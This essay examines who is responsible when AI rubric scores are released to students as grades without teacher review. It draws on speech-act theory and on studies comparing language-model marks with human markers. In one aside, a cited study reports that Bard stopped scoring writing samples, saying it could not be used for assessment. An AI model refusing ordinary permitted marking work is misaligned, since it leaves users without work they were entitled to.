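# Human responsibility for grades released automatically from AI rubric scoring

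## How does an automated rubric score reach a student as a grade?

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark student work. Testing companies have long used it for essays. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Williamson calls it well established in the Graduate Record Examination, taken by applicants to graduate schools, and in the TOEFL test of English. Such systems usually needed specialists to build the software and a stock of essays that people had already marked. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, removed much of that work. A teacher can now paste in an essay and a rubric (a written set of criteria, with a description of the work that earns each level or number of marks) and get a score within seconds.

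Some automated rubric scores reach students before any teacher or examiner has looked at the work. Who should be responsible for such a score depends a good deal on what happens between the student submitting the work and the score appearing in the gradebook.

### From submission to gradebook

A student might upload a history essay to a learning management system, the website where a school sets work and keeps marks. The teacher has attached a rubric with four criteria, worth five marks each. The software sends both to a scoring system, which returns a score for each criterion, say 4, 3, 4 and 3, and a paragraph of comments.

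Software must first turn scanned pages of handwritten work into text. Students in England still write most high-stakes exam answers by hand. Williamson notes that handwriting software built on language models can replace an unusual word with a common one, or "correct" an apparent mistake, so the scoring system may mark text that differs from what the student wrote.

At this stage the 14 out of 20 is only a rubric score, meaning the marks that a person or a system proposes by applying the rubric. A grade is the result that an institution issues to a student and records under its own rules. Release is the act that turns the score into a grade, by making it visible to the student and giving it effect in the institution's records.

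A single software setting can determine whether a score is released before the teacher has opened the essay. With one option, the software holds the score until the teacher has done so. With another, it sends the same score straight to the student and adds it to the term average, and the teacher may first learn of it when the student complains. The teacher can then turn off automatic return, but this doesn't affect essays that have already been returned.

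Automatic release means that an AI score becomes a grade before any person has reviewed that student's work and score. Review here means that a person compares the work with the rubric and the proposed score, and has the power to change the score. A teacher who only scrolls down a column of totals and presses "publish" has not reviewed the grades. Williamson raises a harder case, in which measurement experts monitor the statistics of machine-scored questions, and she leaves open how far that counts as human review. Such monitoring may well be valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to read a particular student's essay.

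The purpose of the 14 also matters. Formative assessment guides learning, while summative assessment counts towards a result, progression or award. A wrong score on a draft essay might lead the student to spend an evening on misguided revision, while the same error on a final exam could lose them a place on a course. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI for Grading & Feedback*, a guide for its teaching staff, treats AI comments on drafts as a possible supplement to an instructor's own, but notes that the early studies had no control group working without AI.

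BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reported that England's Department for Education limits AI to "low-stakes" marking, such as quizzes and homework, and that teachers must check the results. Low-stakes work is not always formative, however, because homework often counts a little towards a term grade. A gradebook that averages every entry can also make a practice score part of a result without anyone deciding that it should.

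### Four release designs

Suppose 200 students submit that history essay. The school could require a person to read each essay alongside its score before approving the grade. This design involves no automatic release and saves the least work. Williamson sees no efficiency gain in it and warns that reviewers may anchor on the machine's number or accept it uncritically.

Alternatively, the software scores every essay and sends a person only those with features that tend to go with less accurate scores, perhaps 20 out of 200. The other 180 grades are released without anyone reading the essays, including any inaccurate scores the software didn't flag. Williamson also worries about fairness. Except on questions with one right answer, a person and a machine in practice apply slightly different criteria, so the 20 students whose essays a person marked have faced a somewhat different test from their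 classmates.

When a person checks a sample, the numbers can be the same, with 20 essays read and 180 not. But the checker reads those 20 to test the system, and the students who wrote them benefit only by luck. This makes a bad mark awkward to deal with. Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark everything, or only the affected answers if somebody can explain what went wrong. A school that samples before release can hold back the whole batch, but one that samples afterwards has to correct grades that students have already seen.

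Finally, the school may release grades without anyone checking them first. All 200 scores become grades as soon as the system produces them, and a person looks at one only if something prompts a query. The system is then the sole marker for every student, as it is for the 180 students whose work nobody reads under flagging or sampling. A school can therefore truthfully say that it has human checks even though no person has reviewed most of its students' grades.

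An exam board can also have a person and a system mark every answer separately, then send the answer to a second person if the two marks differ by too much. Williamson likes that this avoids anchoring. A person marks every answer before any grade goes out, so grades are not released automatically.

### What produces the score

The simplest scoring software applies a fixed rule, which works for one-word answers but not for essays. On a science question whose answer is "oxygen", it awards the mark to everyone who typed that word or any misspelling that examiners decided in advance to accept.

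A feature-based engine measures properties of the text that its designers have selected, such as vocabulary or length, and there may be well over a thousand of them. A formula combines the measurements, using weights that the designers set from essays people have already marked. If the formula is simple enough, an expert can see how it produced a mark, but may not approve of the method. For example, length may help to predict the marks people give even when it earns no credit under the rubric, and the designers have to decide whether to leave it in.

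Developers can also train a neural network on human marks without choosing the features themselves. Training picks up whatever patterns in the text go with high and low marks. Some developers start from scratch, while others take an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, and adjust it on marked essays, a step called fine-tuning. Either way, human judgement enters the scoring only through the marks in the training set, and any bias in those marks enters with it. Even experts cannot trace how the network combines the patterns into a score.

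A general language model needs no marked essays, or at most a few examples in the prompt. The user supplies the rubric and asks for marks. This is appealing because the same model can mark a history essay and then a lab report. English exam boards have a particular reason to be interested because they write new questions for each session and rarely try them out beforehand, so they seldom have marked answers to train on. But Williamson points out that telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the mark scheme into the model.

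The table adapts her comparison of these systems.

| Kind of scoring system | Same essay, same score every time? | Can an expert fully trace the mark? | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | Choice of features; marks on the training essays |
| Neural network trained from scratch on human marks | Yes | No | Marks on the training essays |
| Language model fine-tuned on human marks | Not necessarily | No | Marks on the fine-tuning essays |
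| General language model given a rubric | Not necessarily, and less so than a fine-tuned one | No | The rubric and the prompt |

The lack of repeatability comes largely from the way language models generate text. They usually select each word by a weighted draw, so two runs on the same essay can end in different marks. Carnegie Mellon University cites a 2024 study by Jauhiainen and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 the same assignment, rubric and student work ten times and got the same grade only 68% of the time. It also cites Fuller and Bixby, who ran writing samples through ChatGPT and Claude five times each and found significant discrepancies between runs. (They had to drop a third system, Google's Bard, which scored the samples once and then responded that it could not be used for assessment.)

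These models are several generations old, and current ones may well be more consistent. But a single run still doesn't show whether a second would give the same score. A school could score each essay several times and send those with conflicting scores to a person, but someone has to set that up.

A repeatable score is not necessarily a good one. An engine that overrates long essays will overrate the same long essay every time.

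The model generated the comment under the score as further text, not as a record of how it produced the mark. The comment may be a sensible reading of the essay, so it is easily mistaken for an explanation of the score. Researchers have methods for estimating which parts of an input influenced an output, but Williamson cautions that these can produce misleading explanations. A teacher who wants to justify the 14 to a student will therefore have to go back to the essay and the rubric.

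### What classroom products leave to the teacher

Carnegie Mellon University's guide describes several products its staff already use, which require quite different amounts of grading by a person. Canvas, the university's learning management system, grades multiple-choice and matching questions automatically. For written assignments, the instructor assigns points and writes comments in a tool called SpeedGrader. FeedbackFruits, a suite that works inside Canvas, can assign grades automatically for tasks including peer review, online discussion and document annotation.

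Gradescope falls somewhere in between. Its AI analyses handwriting and groups similar answers, and a grader then scores each group against a rubric. A person chooses every mark, but one choice may apply to thirty students. If the software puts an answer in the wrong group and the grader misses it, the student receives a mark meant for a different answer.

A general chatbot may have no release setting. The teacher gets a score and decides whether to copy it into the gradebook. Copying the score involves a person, but it counts as review only if the teacher also reads the essay. The guide tells staff to check and edit AI output, and not to "haphazardly share unreviewed genAI feedback with students". With a chatbot, that check happens only if the instructor follows the advice.

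### How common is AI scoring?

Teachers' overall use of AI grew quickly and may have levelled off. In the United States, the share who use it in their classrooms rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025. EdWeek's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) put the share at 62%, based on a survey of 590 teachers between August and October 2026.

Grading is a small part of teachers' AI use. Ipsos interviewed 545 US schoolteachers in April and May for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Of the 62% who had used AI in their work, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed. The question combined marks with comments, so the share who get marks from AI may be lower. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 16% of US teachers used AI to grade at least once a month. The two polls used different wording, so the gap is poor evidence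 of a decline.

British figures are similarly low. YouGov surveyed 1,033 UK teachers for Bett, an education technology exhibition, and only 8% of those who use AI mark or grade with it, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives a much higher figure for marking, 46% of teachers in England who have used AI. But that figure is out of order in an otherwise descending list and conflicts with her conclusion that most use lies outside marking, so it may be a misprint.

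University staff report much the same reluctance. *The AI Challenge* (2026) describes a survey of 1,057 US faculty members by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities in autumn 2025. Only 2% graded with generative AI a lot and 9% a little. The sample was not scientific, and some respondents might have been reluctant to admit to the practice, since 71% considered it cheating for a colleague to grade essays this way.

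Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 in which people with university email addresses used Claude for educators' tasks. About 7% concerned assessing students. Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading-related conversations as automation, meaning that the user handed the task over instead of working through it with the model. Yet the 22 Northeastern University faculty members whom the company also consulted rated grading as the task AI did least well. Anthropic could not tell how much the output affected final grades, and an educator who delegated the scoring may still have read every essay afterwards.

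These figures don't show how often grades are released automatically. Ipsos asked whether teachers had used AI to grade, but not whether they had read the work before the student saw the result. Teacher surveys also miss scoring that teachers don't arrange, such as when a state has a contractor score its tests by machine.

Nearly 60% of teachers in a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation had no guidance on using AI to grade or give feedback, K-12 Dive reported. In the Ipsos poll, only 23% of teachers said their school had a formal policy on teachers' use of AI. Teachers who score work with AI therefore probably often decide alone how the scores are released to students.

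## Why does a score released without review count as the institution's judgement?

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, engineering teacher Steven Swanson (2026) describes how two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. He built a tool that scored his students' designs, code and photographs of physical work against his rubric. Its auto-return setting sent the grade and comment to the student without another click from him.

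A student once thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that had motivated the student to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson hadn't written the comment or even seen it. "Nothing about the feedback was inaccurate," he writes, but he removed auto-return in April 2026. The tool still drafts every grade and comment, but it now holds them in a dashboard until he has checked the work.

The comment was accurate about the assignment, but the student also concluded that his teacher, Swanson, had looked at his work and found it promising. That was false, and no improvement to the comment could have made it true. If the student had asked which part of the design Swanson liked, Swanson would have had to open the file for the first time.

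Swanson could have prevented the misunderstanding by telling students that nobody read the comments before they went out, but the grade that came with the comment would still have counted. He now advises schools to say that AI drafts the grades and the teacher reviews them, which would have been untrue under auto-return.

### From a proposed score to a grade

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, studied what people do by saying something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. One of his classes is the verdictive, a finding "upon evidence or reasons as to value or fact". Juries and umpires give verdictives, and Austin's list of verbs for the class includes "grade". (J. O. Urmson, who later edited these lectures, had published an article on the subject, *On Grading*, in 1950.)

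Austin distinguishes verdictives, which give a finding, from exercitives, which use a power to decide that something is to be so. Assessing damages in a court case is a verdictive, while awarding them is an exercitive. A teacher who tells a colleague over lunch that an essay is worth about 14 out of 20 has given an unofficial verdictive, which doesn't change the student's record. Grading normally combines both acts, because the teacher assesses the essay as worth 14 and then awards the student 14 by releasing the mark. With automatic release, the school awards the 14 although nobody there has assessed the essay.

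Austin's account also helps to explain why the award stands. He distinguishes between void utterances, such as "I appoint you" said by someone who isn't entitled to appoint anyone, and faulty ones that still take effect. An acquittal is insincere if the person giving it believes the defendant is guilty, but it is not void. Similarly, if an umpire wrongly gives a batsman out, the batsman is still out.

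If a student guesses a teacher's password and changes a 14 to an 18, the school can strike out the 18 because the student had no authority to give it. If a tired teacher gives a weak essay an 18, the grade is bad, but it stands until someone with authority changes it. A score released automatically also stands, even if it is wrong, because the school authorised its release by choosing that setting or letting the teacher choose it.

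In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle reclassified Austin's speech acts, objecting that Austin's classes overlapped too much. He used the term "declaration" for an utterance that brings about what it describes, as when an employer says "You're fired". Most declarations need an institution and a speaker who holds the right position in it. Some also make a claim about the facts. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that a fielder tagged him off base, and the call settles the matter for the game even if the claim is wrong. Searle explains that such calls are final because the argument has to end somewhere so that the next steps can go ahead.

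A grade fits this description well. The 14 is a claim about how good the essay is by the rubric's standard. Once the school releases it, the school can also use it to calculate the term average and decide who moves up a set.

Searle later expressed the general rule as "X counts as Y in C". *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* explains that X is an object, Y is the status that people assign to it, and C is the context. Here, X is the score that the software has sent to the gradebook, Y is the student's grade, and C is the school's system of assessment. The rule does not require X to have come from someone who read the essay.

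People assign such a status mainly for its consequences. Searle argues in *What Is an Institution?* (2007) that the typical point is to create powers, which for him include obligations as well as rights. If the pass mark is 40, a student who scores 39 may be obliged to resit the exam, while one who scores 40 is entitled to go on to the next year. The time limit for an appeal may also run from the release date. Courts have their own approach to academic results, but the score will already be settled under the institution's procedures.

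If nobody has judged the work before release, the same procedures make it likely that nobody will afterwards. The software that averages the term's grades uses the 14 without checking it, and an examination board that confirms results at the end of the year may see only a column of numbers. After release, nobody has to open the essay unless the student complains. Swanson reports that his tool has sometimes taken off points for work it missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. When the students came to him, he looked at the work and gave the points back. Under auto-return, that would have been the first time a person had judged the work, and a student who didn't complain would have been left with the lower grade.

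Applying Searle's formula to a gradebook raises a difficulty. In a published exchange with Searle, Smith objects that a blip on a bank's computer disk is a record of money, not money itself. By the same reasoning, the 14 in the gradebook might be only a record of the grade. This makes sense when a teacher has marked the essay. If she decides on 14 but types 4 by mistake, the record is wrong, and the school corrects it to match her decision.

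When a score is released automatically, no person has made a grading decision that the recorded entry can be checked against. The school could compare the entry with the scoring system's output, but that would catch a transmission error, not a bad score. The school therefore has to treat the entry as the grade or accept that the student doesn't have one.

### The multiple-choice objection

Schools released scores without review long before language models existed. A scanner marks a multiple-choice test, the result goes into the record, and few people object that no teacher looked at the answer sheet. If this is acceptable, it's hard to see why someone must read an essay before the school releases a grade for it.

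The difference is that a person has judged every possible answer to a multiple-choice test before students sit it. Whoever wrote the answer key decided that B is right and that A, C and D are wrong, so the scanner only has to detect which box the student filled in. If B turns out to be the wrong answer, the school can go back to the person who chose it, change the key and correct every affected score at once.

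An essay rubric leaves far more undecided. The philosophy *Grade descriptors* of the Chinese University of Hong Kong call for language that is "precise rather than vague, natural rather than awkward". This wording does not determine whether a particular student's sentence about Kant is awkward. The descriptors also call for examples "where appropriate", which nobody can judge without reading the essay.

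Some marks are still better than others. *Passing judgement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, holds that some answers to philosophical questions are more plausible than others, even though these questions have no easy or uncontroversially right answers. A marker can be wrong about an essay, but a list of correct answers drawn up in advance won't reveal the mistake.

Wheeler (2025), a learning technologist at the University of Manchester, writes in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, "To mark is to judge." He argues that a marker interprets the work, using knowledge of the subject and a sense of how the student is developing, whereas scoring software recognises patterns. He allows that automation can be useful for large-scale tasks on clearly defined knowledge, which is roughly where answer keys work. His contrast seems a little too sharp. The software he describes, which looks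 for keywords and measures sentence length, resembles older scoring engines more than a current language model, which can produce a relevant comment on an unfamiliar argument. And a human marker with 200 anonymous scripts has little sense of how any of the students are developing.

Teachers can also reduce the discretion that a rubric leaves. Rapaport (2011), in *A Triage Theory of Grading*, proposes full credit for an item that is clearly or substantially correct, minimal credit for one that is clearly or substantially incorrect, and partial credit for everything else. This ends disputes over whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten, but someone must still decide what is "substantially" correct. A criterion such as "names two causes of the First World War" leaves even less to decide, and a teacher could almost write an answer key for it. The reply to the multiple-choice objection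 therefore depends on the criterion, because the case for reading every answer before release weakens as a rubric becomes more like an answer key.

The reply also has a gap. It shows that applying an open rubric takes discretion in each case, but a defender of automatic release can say that the language model supplies that discretion. After all, a professor who hands 200 essays to a teaching assistant may never read them, and we would still say that the university has judged them.

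I think the comparison with the assistant fails because the assistant is a person whom the university has appointed to mark, and a student can ask that person what was wrong with the second paragraph. The need for discretion is not the reason it fails. Searle's account also requires the speaker to hold a position in the institution, and schools give marking positions to people. Whether software could ever hold one depends on what responsibility involves. Swanson thinks software can propose a judgement but "cannot own one".

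### Judging in advance

A school might instead claim that it exercised its judgement when it adopted the system. Suppose its teachers mark 500 essays, and the software's scores are within one mark of theirs on 90% of them. The school decides that this is good enough and turns on automatic release. It based that decision on evidence, so it may seem unfair to say that nobody has judged its grades.

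Institutions often settle cases in advance. If a rule takes off two marks for each day an essay is late, nobody has to deliberate about each late essay. This is compatible with speech-act theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* describes a speech act as an act that a speaker can perform by meaning to perform it. People can mean things in advance. A tenant who sets up a standing order means to pay the rent every month, including the months when she forgets about it. Similarly, a teacher who turns on automatic release means every score that follows to count as a grade.

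This works for the award but not for the assessment. The tenant knows how much she will pay, and paying doesn't require her to believe anything. But for Searle, a judge or umpire who gives a finding also expresses a belief about the case, which is why a judge can lie in giving a verdict, whereas nobody can lie in declaring war. When the teacher turns on the setting, he doesn't know that this essay will get 14, let alone why, and no one else at the school has formed a belief about the essay either.

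The school does have some basis for its belief about essays in general. Austin observes that if you tell him there are fifty people in the next room when you are in no position to know, he can only regard you as guessing. The school is more like someone who hasn't looked into the room but knows that fifty people booked seats and that most people who book turn up. That person can reasonably say "about fifty", but can't say whether any particular person is there. Similarly, if the next 200 essays resemble those in the trial, the school should expect about 20 of the scores to be more than one mark out, but it doesn't know which 20.

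I think the objection succeeds in part. The school did make a judgement, and the people who accepted that error rate should answer for accepting it. For a homework exercise worth 1% of the year's result, a judgement about the procedure may be enough. But that judgement doesn't explain why this essay earned 14. If the student asks why, the school can describe the trial or have a teacher read the essay. The teacher may well agree with the 14, but she will be making a new judgement, because nobody at the school had judged the essay before.

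The objection also applies only to schools that tested or tuned the tool beforehand. Swanson could claim better than most to have judged in advance, since he built the tool himself and spent hours tuning it to his own assignment, handouts and rubric. A teacher who accepts a vendor's default setting has done none of this. Even a school that ran a careful trial in September would need to repeat it if the vendor replaced the language model in January.

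### A binding grade that nobody has judged

Calling a grade "the institution's judgement" can mean that the grade binds the institution, so that under its own rules the 14 is the student's result until someone with authority changes it. It can also mean that someone in the institution has judged the essay.

Usually a teacher reads an essay, decides on 14 and releases the grade, which means she has judged the work and the school is bound by her mark. If she has marked the essay but not yet released the grade, she has judged it but the school is not yet bound. When the 14 is released automatically, the school is bound by it even though nobody there has judged the essay.

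Institutions can issue grades that no individual believes are right. If one examiner gives an essay 12 and another gives it 16, a rule may set the grade at 14, although neither examiner thinks 14 is right. But both examiners read the essay, and the 14 depends on what they decided. So for a grade to count as a judgement of an answer, it seems enough that it rests on people's judgements of that answer. A multiple-choice grade meets this standard because somebody judged each possible answer when writing the key. A score from a system trained on human marks also rests on human judgements, but they are judgements of other students' essays.

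Swanson's story is about a comment rather than a grade. Austin puts commending and congratulating in a separate class from verdictives because they express an attitude towards someone. Encouragement that nobody felt loses much of its value once the student finds out, and a teacher can avoid misleading students by telling them where the comments come from. But a grade has the same effect whatever the student knows about it, so a student who has read in the syllabus that no teacher looks at the essays can still miss a place on a course because of the score of 14.

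The 14 counts as the school's judgement whether or not it is accurate. If a careful teacher would also have given 14, the student has lost no marks. But the school can't dismiss the score as mere computer output while using it to decide who gets the place. And if the student asks what the teacher thought of the essay, the school would have to admit that the teacher hasn't read it.

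## How closely do automated scores match those of trained markers?

A released score binds the school even if nobody there has read the essay, so it matters how often a trained marker would have given the same score. Researchers usually test this by running the software on work that people have already marked. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which correlations with human markers ranged from 0.38 to 0.95. The correlation depends a lot on what the software is marking, and even when it is high, the software can still make errors that matter to students.

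### Measuring agreement

Suppose a teacher gives five students 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 out of 20, and a scoring system gives them 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The correlation between the two sets of marks is 1, the highest possible value, because correlation measures only whether the marks rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. But if the pass mark is 10, the student whom the teacher gave 9 passes with the system's mark of 10.

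Average error does reflect the extra mark. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two marks, whichever is higher, and here it is one mark. Bias is the average gap with its direction kept, and here it is plus one. Both are useful because a system that gives half the class two marks too many and the other half two marks too few has a bias of zero but a mean absolute error of two.

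Studies of automated scoring often report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, as well. It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that would arise if each gave out the same marks as before, but to students at random. When the possible marks are evenly spaced, the formula comes to:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired marks ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

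A QWK of 1 means the marks are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, one gap of four marks counts as much as sixteen gaps of one mark.

If a teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a system gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, the squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average expected by chance, found by pairing each of the teacher's marks with each of the system's, is 1.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67. The correlation is higher, at 0.89, because it does not penalise the system's narrower range of marks.

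QWK can mislead too. It is 0.94 for the five students who each gained a mark, even though one of them passed when the teacher would have failed her. QWK also depends on how widely the students' marks are spread. In a class whose marks are close together, ordinary errors can change the students' order, and QWK falls even if the average error is no larger than in other classes.

### Psychology assignments at three universities

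*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 761 psychology assignments that students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had submitted for their degrees. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash because they could not run Google's larger models reliably on that many assignments. None of the three models saw marked examples, and a teacher using a general chatbot would usually not provide any either.

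The researchers wrote 27 prompts by varying three things. They included no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric. They left out the usual distribution of grades, included it, or included it with a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle. They told the model to give a mark straight away, to judge each criterion first, or to choose a degree class first. They tried all 27 prompts on 153 assignments, chose the one with the lowest error for each model, and then tested the models on the other 608 assignments.

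The table gives the results for the method with the highest QWK at each university, which was always an average of the three models' marks. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two markers place the work.

| University | Assignments tested | Spread of human marks (standard deviation) | QWK | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error, out of 100 | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
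| Cambridge | 106 | 9.0 | 0.616 | 0.68 | 5.2 | 61% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 7.0 | 0.420 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 11.2 | 0.345 | 0.39 | 8.3 | 35% |

In British universities, a First starts at 70, an upper second at 60 and a lower second at 50, so the automated scores at Manchester Metropolitan would have put almost two in three assignments in a different class from the examiners' marks. The average error was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was much lower at Nottingham, where the human marks were closer together.

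It's less clear why Manchester Metropolitan did so badly. The researchers suspected the wider range of grades there, according to the University of Cambridge's news report on the project, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. But in the analysis by Corsi and colleagues, the mix of grades accounts for only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even on work that examiners had placed in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could lie in the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, and the study can't show which. A university therefore can't assume that its error rate will match another university's.

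Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. They also cite a 1990 study in which pairs of examiners marked exam answers blind, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.72. Because these figures are correlations, they should be compared with the rank correlations in the table, not with QWK. Cambridge's 0.68 is within both ranges, Nottingham's 0.48 is just above the bottom of both, and Manchester Metropolitan's 0.39 is below both.

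The comparison is loose because the older studies used other students' work, but it might suggest that a language model at Cambridge is about as good as a second examiner. Each of the 761 assignments also carries a single agreed mark, so nobody knows how closely a second examiner at Manchester Metropolitan would have matched the first. If human agreement there is also poor, some of the apparent machine error comes from the difficulty of marking those assignments consistently.

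In this trial, the full rubric did not make any model's marks more accurate, though a teacher who uploads one would naturally expect it to. It made almost no difference to Claude and GPT, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and the best prompt for GPT contained only the summary.

### Marks bunched in the middle

All three models used a narrower range of marks than the examiners. When examiners marked two assignments ten marks apart, the models typically put them about three marks apart. The models' averaged marks were 11.6 too high for work that examiners had placed below 50, and 11.9 too low for work that had earned a First. They were most accurate between 60 and 64. An essay that deserved 74 might well receive 62, and the student would miss a First.

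Some of this gap would appear between two human examiners. If a second examiner re-marked only the essays that the first had put above 70, the new marks would probably be lower on average, because essays that the first examiner marked too generously are more likely to be in that group. But this effect wouldn't reduce the overall spread of the second examiner's marks, so it doesn't explain why the spread of the models' marks was only 46% to 83% of the human spread. Choosing prompts for their low error may also have favoured cautious marking, since an unsure marker can keep errors small by staying close to the average.

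The prompt warned the models about the bunching and told them to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. This improved none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate.

Claude marked too low on average, so Corsi and colleagues also tried adding 3.9 marks to each of its scores. This reduced the mean absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. When they instead adjusted the scores to match both the average and the spread of the human marks, QWK rose to 0.49, but the mean absolute error rose to 7.6 because widening the spread also enlarged individual errors. A vendor who reported only QWK could present this as an improvement, even though students' marks were, on average, further from the examiner's.

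Averaging several models' scores works well when their errors are independent, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Here all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The average was statistically no better than the best single model at any of the universities, but using it didn't require knowing in advance which model would do best. The three models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were furthest from the examiners, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a score is right.

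Some of the shared errors could be the examiners' rather than the models'. If an examiner misjudged an essay and all three models judged it correctly, the comparison would record three machine errors in the same direction. With only one human mark for each assignment, the study can't rule this out, and Corsi and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate noise in the human marks from real divergence. However, it's hard to see how examiners' mistakes could explain the bunching.

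The models' confidence ratings were no use for finding errors. Each model rated its confidence in every mark from 0 to 100, but the ratings hardly varied within each model. They averaged 60 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini. Claude's confidence was unrelated to its error, and GPT and Gemini were very slightly more confident when their marks were further off. The ratings would be little help to a school that planned to have people check only the low-confidence scores.

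The scores were at least repeatable. When the researchers had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, Claude and Gemini gave the same degree class every time on at least 98% of the assignments, and GPT did so on 87%. These models are much more consistent than the older version of ChatGPT that repeated its grade only 68% of the time. Comparing repeat runs would therefore expose few of the newer models' mistakes.

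A smaller study in another subject found the same bunching, with strong essays losing marks and weak ones gaining them. Cardiff University's announcement, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), describes how William Kay and colleagues at Cardiff and the University of Melbourne had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four kinds of prompt. The announcement doesn't name the versions, so it's hard to know how far the results apply to current models. In all but one case the average mark was higher than the human average, by as much as 16.1 marks, and the largest gap on a single essay was 40 marks. Corsi and colleagues' models, by contrast, marked too low on average.

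According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), the AI's overall marks in Kay's study were fairly close to human marks on average, but its marks for individual criteria were not. Errors on individual criteria can easily cancel out in the total. Suppose a teacher would have given the history essay 4, 3, 4 and 3 on its four criteria, and the software gives 3, 4, 3 and 4. Both totals are 14, but the software's score on every criterion is wrong, and a student who uses the breakdown to decide what to work on will choose the wrong things.

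Kay and colleagues also suggest that models may struggle to distinguish words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" in a rubric. That might help explain why the full rubrics had so little effect in the psychology study. In the summary of Cambridge's grade boundaries, for example, a First requires "excellent range and command of material" and an upper second requires "good knowledge".

### Much closer agreement on a handwritten exam

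AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, reports far better results. Sixty students agreed to let Claude Code mark their midterm exam answers, which were handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English and marked out of 20. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for having Claude carry out tasks on a computer, and AlGhamdi ran it with Claude Opus 4.6. It read the marking scheme, divided the papers among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes.

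AlGhamdi had already marked 20 of the papers without seeing Claude's scores. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97 and a mean absolute error of 0.85 marks. Claude's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average.

These figures somewhat overstate how closely the system matched the human marker. AlGhamdi calculated them after re-examining disagreements between the two sets of marks and changing eleven of the human marks for individual items and seven of Claude's. Before these changes, Claude's bias was 1.13 marks. On a separate set of 15 papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the correlation was 0.95 and the bias 1.18. Those results are probably a better guide to automatic release, because no one would reconcile the marks before students saw them. With a bias of about one mark and a pass mark of 10, this system was much like the invented one that adds a mark to every script.

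Both studies used Claude Opus 4.6, so the model version doesn't explain the difference from the psychology results. In the psychology study, the rank correlation between Claude's marks and the examiners' was between 0.43 and 0.63. Claude's marks were 3.6 out of 100 too low on the psychology assignments but, after AlGhamdi's corrections, the equivalent of 3.4 too high on the graphics exam. A university that adjusted Claude's marks based on one study would have made them less accurate in the other. The set-ups did differ, because AlGhamdi gave the model detailed instruction files and a high reasoning effort setting, which may have helped.

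The exam was also easier to mark consistently. Five of its 20 marks were for multiple-choice questions, and most of the rest were for short items worth half a mark or one mark. Each short item had a list of the points its answer needed, which is close to the answer key of a multiple-choice test. Errors on small items can also cancel out in the total, so a correlation of 0.97 gives little indication of how often item marks differed. Before the corrections, about a quarter of them differed by at least half a mark.

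Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mark 70 handwritten sociology exams, and the scores correlated more strongly with human marks when the prompt included model answers. Both GPT models are now old, but there is no obvious reason why a list of expected points would have stopped helping.

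AlGhamdi taught the course, wrote the exam and marking scheme, and was the only human marker. Claude therefore had the marker's standards in writing and only had to match one person. The psychology assignments, by contrast, came from 50 modules at three universities. Another instructor might have marked the graphics exam differently, but without a second human marker, the size of any difference is unknown. The students' totals also had a standard deviation equivalent to 14 marks out of 100, compared with 7 to 11 in the psychology study, and a wider spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. The sample was small, at 20 papers.

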